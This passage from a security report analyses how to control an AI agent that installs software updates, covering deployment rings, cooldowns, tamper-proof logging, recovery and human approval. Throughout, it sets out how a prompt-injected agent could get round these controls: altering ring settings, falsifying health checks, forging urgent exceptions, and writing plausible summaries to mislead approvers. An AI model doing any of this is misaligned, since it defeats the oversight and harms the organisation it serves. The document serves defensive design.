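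Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't restore those already caught in a reboot loop, according to heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike now sends each configuration update to a small test group and then to successively larger rings. It collects data from each ring for a while before moving to the next, and reverses the update if it finds a problem. It also fixed the sensor so it can't read past the end of the list, and gave customers control over when and where they receive these updates. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or keep a machine on a particular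 version of the configuration. The sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, and a separate toolkit can repair machines outside the normal update channel. This is the company's own account, and it gives no test results for these measures.

### What rings gain and what they cost

Suppose the example organisation divides its endpoints into rings of 100, 1,000 and 8,900 machines, and begins updating each ring 24 hours after the previous one. Suppose also that a malicious update does harm as soon as it is installed, and staff detect the harm after six hours. By then the update has reached only the 100 machines in the first ring. Without rings, a management server that completes 5,000 installations an hour would have reached all 10,000 machines within two hours.

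Releasing updates in rings also delays legitimate ones. The 1,000 machines in the second ring wait 24 hours and the 8,900 in the third wait 48, which adds up to 451,200 machine-hours of delayed patching, or about 45 hours per machine on average. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that an update fixes, the machines are exposed while they wait.

A rate limit, which caps how many machines an update can reach in an hour, is a poor substitute for rings. To limit a malicious update to 100 machines in six hours, the organisation would have to allow only about 17 installations an hour. At that rate, a legitimate update would take 25 days to reach every machine. Rings are faster because the organisation can speed up once the first machines have run the update safely.

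Rate limits are more useful for orders that should never be large. For example, few IT departments need to wipe more than a handful of laptops a day, so a low limit could slow a mass wipe like the one at Stryker. The limit has to count machines across all orders, because otherwise a hijacked agent could split one large order into hundreds of small ones.

Between rings, the management server runs health checks to see whether the updated machines still start, report in and run their main programs. It can stop the rollout automatically if too many fail. A missing report has to count as a failure, because a crashed machine can't report an error. These checks should quickly catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, but they are much weaker against malware that copies passwords and leaves everything else working.

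The calculation depends heavily on the table's assumption that staff detect the code six hours after it first acts. An attacker can make the code wait before it does anything.

| How long the code stays dormant | When staff detect it | Machines reached with rings | Machines reached without rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Hour 6 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 24 hours | Hour 30 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 48 hours | Hour 54 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
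| 72 hours | Hour 78 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Code that stays dormant for 72 hours defeats both arrangements, because every machine has installed it before anyone sees a problem. Rings might still give staff some time to respond if each copy counts 72 hours from its own installation. Staff who detect the code at hour 78 would then have 18 hours before it acts on the second ring and 42 hours before it acts on the third. An attacker can prevent this by making every copy act on the same date.

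Malicious code can also target only a few machines, for example the laptops of 50 administrators. A first ring of 100 machines chosen at random would include at least one of those laptops only about 40% of the time. The organisation could put a few machines of every kind in the first ring, but some of its most sensitive machines would then get each update first.

### Keeping the agent away from the rollout settings

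Rings offer no protection if a hijacked agent can change their settings. It could put all 10,000 machines in the first ring, cut the interval between rings to zero or record a failed health check as a success. Staff should therefore keep these settings in the policy service, where the agent can't change them. The health data should come directly from the installers and monitoring tools, not from the agent's summary.

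The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend constraints that agents can't override, and rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Bilal and colleagues propose separate requirements for staged rollout and rollback at each level of autonomy, so an agent given the authority to install updates would also face stricter limits on how those updates spread.

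If the agent is allowed to pause a rollout, each pause should expire after a few hours unless a person extends it, so that a hijacked agent can't block a security fix indefinitely.

Rings also fail if an attacker takes over the server that enforces them, as happened to the management servers in the Kaseya attack. Staff could guard against this by signing each ring's start time with a key kept off the server. Each installer could then refuse the update until its ring's start time. The installer would also need a trustworthy clock and a ring assignment that the server couldn't change.

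### Waiting before adopting a new release

An organisation can also wait before installing a new release on any machine. Software developers call this a dependency cooldown. Their tools ignore any package version younger than a set age, often seven days, which gives people time to find and remove a malicious version. PyPI (2026) recommends the practice in its report on two compromised packages, using three days as its example.

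Recent attacks on open-source packages suggest that even a short wait can help. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists how long five malicious releases were available:

| Package | Date | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | May 2026 | 30 minutes |
| Bitwarden CLI | April 2026 | 93 minutes |
| axios | March 2026 | 2–3 hours |
| Nx | August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
| node-ipc | May 2026 | Less than 24 hours |

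A one-day wait would have blocked all five, as well as the malicious releases of Cline and Microsoft's Agent Framework. AWS notes that several of the attacks in its list produced valid provenance records, so checking provenance alone wouldn't have stopped them. A waiting period still works because it depends only on the release's age.

Other attacks last longer. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who made the case for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) quotes his finding that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. Some malware goes undetected for much longer than any practical waiting period. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024,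 with 37,100 downloads. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months.

Lists of known attacks probably make detection look faster than it is, because they can't include malware that nobody has found. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) warns that attackers could delay their code until the waiting period is over, and that code which doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover. Most of the evidence also comes from public registries, where outsiders can inspect every release, so it is much weaker evidence about commercial software that only paying customers receive.

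*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install a release works only because other people install it first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, the malware would be discovered a week later. This would be true if only victims found malware, but scanners can find it without any victims. For example, StepSecurity flagged the malicious Cline release after 14 minutes. In a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, the scanner in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, with two false alarms a day. The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss, because someone has to run it before its behaviour reveals it.

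The second objection, which *on dependency cooldowns* raises, is that waiting delays security fixes. For the example organisation, a seven-day wait would add 10,000 machines × 168 hours = 1.68 million machine-hours of delay to every update, nearly four times the delay from the rings. Most organisations therefore need exceptions for urgent fixes. An attacker could try to exploit these exceptions with an advisory that describes a malicious release as an urgent fix, so that the agent installs it immediately.

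A badly written exception to the waiting period can also let a malicious update through. AWS provides sample scripts that skip the wait for packages with known flaws. The Python script selects a version listed as a fix, but the npm script installs the newest version. If an attacker had just published a malicious version of a package with an older known flaw, the npm script could install that version on its first day. AWS says the scripts only demonstrate the idea and need more work before production use. A safer exception would name one exact version and require approval from a person who had checked it with the publisher.

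The code-scanning company Semgrep uses a one-week wait and lets its developers make their own exceptions. Its *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) describes the wait as a secure default, not a rigid control. That freedom may suit developers who choose packages for one project, but a hijacked agent that had it could exempt whatever the attacker wanted to install.

Waiting periods are still uncommon, even among popular projects. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates. They found that 135 had adopted its waiting period within ten months of the feature's release. The most common setting was seven days. The study didn't measure how many attacks the waiting period prevented.

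A waiting period also fails if copies of a malicious release remain available after the original is removed. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) found 2,289 malicious versions of Go programming language modules. At least 99.4% of those no longer visible on GitHub could still be downloaded from the Go proxy, a service that stores copies of modules. Staff therefore need to check their internal repository against lists of known malicious releases before the wait ends.

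### Noticing an attack

Staff who investigate a hijacked agent need records that it couldn't alter. The management server, policy service and installers should each send their records to a separate log server as events happen. That server should let them add entries but not change or delete any, and the agent shouldn't manage it. Malware with the highest rights on a laptop can falsify the laptop's later records, but not those already sent. A laptop that stops sending records while still online should trigger an alert.

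The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system's own logs. For patching, staff can compare three lists: the updates that the policy service approved, the orders that the management server sent, and the files that the installers report. Each mismatch suggests a different problem:

- If the server sent an order that the policy service never approved, someone may have bypassed the policy service.
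- If a machine has software that nobody ordered, an attacker may be using another route to it.
- If a machine lacks an update that the server ordered, the installation may have failed or someone may have blocked it.

The comparison should use each file's hash as well as its version number, because the version number looked right in the TrueConf attack. An infected machine can report a false hash, so staff should occasionally inspect a sample of machines with tools that don't run on the installed system. If the publisher signed the malicious release and staff approved it, all three lists will match, so the comparison will miss it.

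Alerts on actions outside the approved plan are simpler because they don't require judging whether some text looks malicious. If the policy service accepted one PDF reader update for 200 finance laptops, any script, wipe command or installation on a server under that approval should raise an alert and stop the job. These alerts require a precise plan, and they miss harmful actions that fit within it.

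Monitoring the model itself could help explain what went wrong. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose recording the source of each retrieved document and a hash of the text the model received, and flagging tool results that contain instructions where there should be data. In the example organisation, the records could show which ticket misled the agent and whether somebody had edited it since. Zhang and colleagues also argue that researchers have largely neglected monitoring after deployment.

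There appears to be no published figure for how often monitoring catches a hijacked patch-management agent. The closest measurements cover only parts of the problem. Filters missed most of the attacks in the telemetry study, and scanners missed almost half of the malicious plugins in the study of hooks. The PyPI trial reports how many malicious packages the scanner found each day, but that count doesn't show how many it missed. An organisation could measure its own detection rate by planting harmless test attacks, such as an unapproved order for a benign package, and recording how many raise an alert. It could also record how long staff take to respond.

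### Recovering from a malicious update

The six agencies advise organisations to develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but they don't list the steps. The order of steps below is based on how the example organisation's update channel works.

1. Stop the update channel. Staff should block all orders from the management server, including those already waiting. If they cancelled only the agent's key, the installers could still carry out orders that the server had accepted earlier. Staff also need a way to do this without the server's cooperation, such as a network rule that cuts it off from the endpoints.
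2. Revoke the agent's credentials. This includes its accounts for tickets, logs and repositories, any access to a signing service, and any accounts or tokens it created. Staff then test that each old credential no longer works.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff should copy the agent's memory, recent inputs, the suspicious artefact and the disks of a few affected machines before anyone restarts or erases them. They can't rely on repeating the attack later, because an agent may act differently even when it receives the same prompt.
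4. Replace the signing keys. If the agent or any affected machine could use a signing key, staff should use the offline root key to approve a new one and withdraw the old one. They also have to check and re-sign the legitimate packages that relied on the old key. If the attacker obtained enough root keys, staff have to install a new root on each machine by some other means.
5. Rebuild the affected machines through an independent path. Staff should use clean installation files from before the attack, a separate server and new administrator accounts. They should start with the directory servers, the management server and the administrators' own machines, because an attacker who still controls any of these could infect the rebuilt endpoints again.

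The order can change. If malware is erasing disks, for instance, disconnecting the affected machines comes first. The first two steps should take minutes, so staff need to know in advance who is allowed to order them. Stopping the update channel also stops legitimate security fixes, so staff who have never practised it may hesitate.

The rings make the biggest difference when machines have to be rebuilt. If a technician needs 30 minutes for each machine, rebuilding 100 machines takes 50 hours of work, which ten people could finish in a day. Rebuilding all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working weeks for fifty technicians working eight hours a day. Automation could shorten this considerably, but only if the organisation had already prepared a system that didn't depend on the compromised channel.

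Uninstalling the malicious update is much quicker than rebuilding a machine, but it isn't enough. The code ran with the highest rights, so it could have installed other programs that the uninstaller doesn't remove. It could also have sent passwords, keys and login sessions to the attacker, who can use them from another computer long after the update is removed. Staff therefore have to replace every credential stored or used on an affected machine. They should do this from a clean machine, and nobody should enter a new password on an affected machine until staff have rebuilt it, since the malware could steal that password too.

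The patch-management agent is a poor choice for this repetitive work, even though it already has information on the endpoints and can reach them all. The hostile text may still be in its memory, its tickets or the logs it would read during the repair, and could lead it to reinstall the malicious version or report infected machines as clean. A fresh copy built on the same model wouldn't solve this, because the same text would probably mislead it too. Using either copy would also mean restoring the powerful credentials that staff had just revoked.

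People and fixed scripts should do the repair instead. Once staff know how the attacker got in, they can restart the agent with an empty memory and new credentials, and let it only recommend updates at first. They should let it install updates again only after they have closed the route the attacker used and tested the agent against the same attack.

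## Should an agent be allowed to install updates without a person's approval?

The case for letting an agent install updates without approval is that people patch too slowly. Recent figures partly support this, although many come from companies that sell patching tools.

### How quickly organisations patch

Microsoft fixed 974 vulnerabilities in its September 2026 release, 1,413 in October and 1,094 in November, according to Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). Splashtop sells endpoint-management software, but its November figure comes from Microsoft's release notes. A year earlier the average was about 100 a month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), and Microsoft credits AI with helping to find so many more. Some November counts are higher because they include flaws in Chromium, the open-source code behind several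 browsers. Lambert (2026) counts 1,240 in *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook*, adding 165 Chromium flaws and leaving out 19 other entries.

These counts overstate how many decisions a person would have to make, because one package can fix hundreds of flaws and needs only one approval. Windows accounted for 726 of the November flaws, and Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026) lists a single main package for three versions of Windows 11.

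Attackers also use very few of the flaws. About 95,000 vulnerabilities across all vendors have received CVE numbers this year, and only 217 have reached the US agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, another seller of patching software, gave these figures to Krebs on Security.

It is hard to say how much time defenders have to fix the flaws that attackers use. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a median of zero days between publication and exploitation for flaws from 2025 and 2026, compared with 771 days for flaws from 2018. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

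The two medians differ so much partly because they cover different flaws. Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so its 2026 group (only 44 flaws at the May audit) can't yet include 2026 flaws that attackers will first exploit in 2027. Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, counts every flaw with new evidence of exploitation in the period, including old ones. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), whose author works on a competing database, objects that CVE dates often differ from the date a flaw became public. This would affect Garrity's median too.

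Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day they were published. Faster patching can't prevent those first attacks, but it can protect organisations attackers reach later. About 200 flaws showed evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, in line with his figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of urgent fixes therefore doesn't seem to have grown with the total, although some evidence of exploitation appears late.

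Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws on CISA's list. The more than 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's annual report on data breaches fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. These delays matter because 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, more than began any other way, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

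Qualys, a security company that sells tools for fixing flaws, supplied patching records for Verizon's report. In the company's own analysis, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. Abbasi suggests that human triage, fixed maintenance periods and approval steps limit how fast any organisation can patch, and recommends autonomous repair.

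Abbasi's figures show the delay but not its cause, because they don't compare organisations that require approval with those that don't. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had 16 of the listed flaws to patch in 2025. Approving the fixes for 16 flaws can't take much staff time. Finding the affected machines, testing the fixes and arranging restarts probably takes far longer, and an agent could help with much of that without being allowed to install anything.

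### Can installing updates count as a low-risk task?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they don't say whether patching is one. They recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The basic agent in the example organisation fails on all three. A bad order can affect 10,000 machines. Nobody can put a reliable limit on how likely one is, since any employee can write a ticket and the agent may install any package from any repository. Staff can usually reverse a faulty update, but they can't take back passwords that a malicious one has already sent to an attacker.

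There is a better case for letting the redesigned agent install updates without a person's approval. Staff have already accepted each artefact in the catalogue, so the agent decides only when to install it and on which machines. Installing software still has a high impact, but the agent no longer makes the most dangerous decision, which is whether to trust the file. If it picks a bad time or the wrong group, the first ring limits the damage to 100 machines, and staff can usually undo it.

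Installing updates on ordinary laptops without a person's approval can reasonably be called "low-risk". "Non-sensitive" is harder to justify, because even an ordinary laptop holds passwords and login sessions. Neither description fits directory servers or clinical workstations.

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. A signature on the catalogue arguably meets this requirement because it covers a particular file, but approving a process months in advance, as in the Tanium and ServiceNow product, does not.

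### What a person's approval adds

If a person must approve each update, an attacker has to get a malicious order past that person as well as hijack the agent. Suppose each injection attempt has a 1% chance of producing a malicious order, and the approver rejects 80% of such orders (an invented figure). Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one malicious order gets through falls from 63% without approval to about 18% with it. If staff suspend the agent as soon as they reject a malicious order, the chance falls to about 13%.

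The benefit of approval disappears if the approver stops reading the requests. People who see many harmless requests may start to approve them automatically, which security staff call approval fatigue. If the example organisation's agent submits 300 orders a day and each needs a five-minute review, the reviews take 25 hours a day. One person could finish in two and a half hours by spending 30 seconds on each, but that is too little time to check an update properly.

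The organisation could instead require approval once per release and then roll the update out to each ring automatically. With 300 products and two releases of each a month, staff would make about 30 decisions per working day, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes each.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Researchers have observed it in pilots and doctors, but there seems to be little direct evidence about administrators who approve an AI agent's updates. Neither the telemetry experiments nor the attack on Google's repository tested whether a false account would fool human reviewers.

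Human review stopped every attack in one of the Progent tests, but the reviewer had few requests to read. AI code reviewers approved almost every harmful change that came with a carefully written description. Human reviewers may do better, but an organisation shouldn't assume so. It can test its approvers by occasionally adding harmless but clearly improper orders to the queue and counting how many they approve.

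### What the approver needs to see

An approver who sees only the agent's summary can judge only whether it is plausible, and a hijacked agent can write a plausible summary. To decide independently, the approver needs four facts from systems that the agent can't change.

| Fact | Where it should come from | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact's hash, and whether it matches the catalogue | Policy service | A different file under a familiar name |
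| The artefact's source: publisher, repository, signing key and release date | Catalogue and repository records | A lookalike package, or a release that is only hours old |
| The machines affected | Management server | An order for 10,000 machines that the agent describes as a fix for one department |
| The way back: the version to restore, and when staff last tested restoring it | Staff's test records | An update that staff can't undo, or a fallback version with a known flaw |

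Few people can reliably compare two 64-character hashes by eye, so software should do it and display the result. The approval should be a signature that covers both the hash and the machine group. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for one file and then deploy another. The approver should also sign on a device that the agent doesn't manage.

If the agent claims that a fix is urgent, the approver should look up the flaw in CISA's list or contact the publisher directly, without following a link from the agent. After that check, the agent's summary can still be useful, for example to explain why the agent chose this group first.

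A person's approval does little to stop an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because all four facts would have looked right to the approver. Deployment rings and waiting periods are more useful there.

### Positions between full autonomy and approving everything

An organisation can give the agent different degrees of autonomy for different classes of risk. Lambert's column sorts Microsoft's November updates similarly, putting Windows, Office, Exchange and browsers on a "Patch Now" schedule and SQL Server and developer tools on the standard one. His classes determine how fast to patch, but an organisation could also use classes to decide who approves an update. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent could assign the classes itself, an attacker could avoid the approval step just by tricking it into classing a dangerous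 order as routine.

Severity scores are a poor basis for these classes. The only flaw fixed in Microsoft's November release that attackers were known to be using was in Outlook, and Microsoft rated it Moderate, with a score of 6.5 out of 10. Splashtop notes that this was the third month in a row that the exploited flaw was rated below Critical. A rule that sent out patches immediately only for flaws scoring 9.0 or more, like the recommendation in Microsoft's Intune agent, would have delayed this one. A fixed program that checks CISA's list would have flagged it.

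Two people should approve any change to the update channel itself, such as adding a repository, accepting a new signing key, changing the rings or giving the agent more rights. Such changes should be rare, so the extra work is small. If each approver independently misses 20% of malicious changes, both will miss 4% of them. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the figure could be close to 20%. The agencies suggest combining human approval with agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, but the same text may mislead all the agents if they are built on the same model.

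An organisation doesn't need a language model for much of its routine patching. The agencies advise considering other, possibly less risky, solutions for repetitive tasks. A fixed program can install every accepted browser update on schedule, and text in a ticket can't stop it. The program can't interpret a release note that warns against installing the update on older hardware, but a language model with read-only access could flag the warning for staff. This arrangement is less convenient, but it removes the most direct way for a malicious ticket to cause an installation.

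The fourth option is to block an attack temporarily and patch later. At a conference in November 2026, Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec told organisations to measure time to mitigate instead of time to patch. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports his example, PHP2Shell, a flaw that became public in October. The first reported attempts to exploit it after disclosure came within 19 minutes, and Amazon had detected one four days before disclosure. Even an autonomous agent could hardly test an update and roll it out in rings within 19 minutes.

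O'Brien recommends measures that organisations can put in place before anyone finds a particular flaw, such as blocking suspicious behaviour and allowing only approved programs to run. Symantec benefits from this advice because it sells security products, but the argument about timing still holds. Mitigation can interrupt legitimate work, however, and it leaves the flaw in place. A "temporary" measure also gives staff a reason to postpone the real fix. If the mitigation is a script that runs on every endpoint, it is as dangerous as an update and needs the same controls.

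### Two updates in the example organisation

Google's Chrome release of 3 November 2026, which fixed 213 flaws according to Krebs on Security, is an example of a routine browser update. The Outlook flaw is an example of an emergency. If a user opens a malicious message file, Outlook connects to the attacker's server and can leak a scrambled form of the user's login secret, which the attacker can use to impersonate them.

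| Arrangement | Routine browser update | Emergency Outlook fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs alone | Needs no staff time, but leaves a hijacked agent free to act | Starts within minutes at any hour, as would a forged emergency |
| A person approves every order | Adds a decision that is almost always yes | Starts quickly if someone is on duty |
| Autonomy by risk class | The agent orders it through the normal rings | A person approves the order and shorter rings |
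| Two people approve channel changes | Not needed | Needed only for a new source or a change to the standing rules |
| Fixed rules without a language model | Installs on schedule | Works if the rules use CISA's list and cover the right product |
| Mitigation first | Rarely worth the disruption | Reduces the risk while the fix goes through the rings |

For the browser, fixed rules are the best choice, and the redesigned agent is acceptable if staff want it to choose convenient times. Requiring people to approve each order would mostly train them to click "yes". But the rules can't depend on the product alone. About a week after the 3 November release, Google issued another Chrome update with only nine fixes, including one for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

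A person should approve the Outlook fix, because it justifies skipping the normal waiting period and shortening the deployment rings, both of which an attacker would want for a malicious update. The approver also has to check that the order names the right package. According to Splashtop, the fix comes with the Office updates, so an organisation that installed only the Windows update would still be vulnerable.

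Approval adds little delay if someone is available. An hour's wait adds 10,000 machine-hours of delay, compared with 451,200 for the normal rings. If staff cut the interval between rings from 24 hours to two, the rings add 37,600 machine-hours, so the total delay, including approval, is about a tenth of the usual. The rollout would still finish well within the two weeks CISA gave federal agencies to fix the flaw.

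The delay is much longer if nobody responds. In a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, detection took 19 minutes but the response began only 19 hours later, according to Symantec's analysis. At the example organisation, a 19-hour wait for approval would add 190,000 machine-hours of delay. An organisation that requires approval for emergency updates therefore needs someone on call at night.

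It can also prepare a mitigation that takes effect if nobody answers within, say, 30 minutes. For the Outlook flaw, this could be a firewall rule that stops laptops from making the kind of connection to outside servers that the attack relies on. Staff would write and test the rule in advance, and a fixed program would switch it on when CISA listed a matching flaw. An attacker who triggered the rule with a false alarm would block some network traffic until morning but couldn't install anything.
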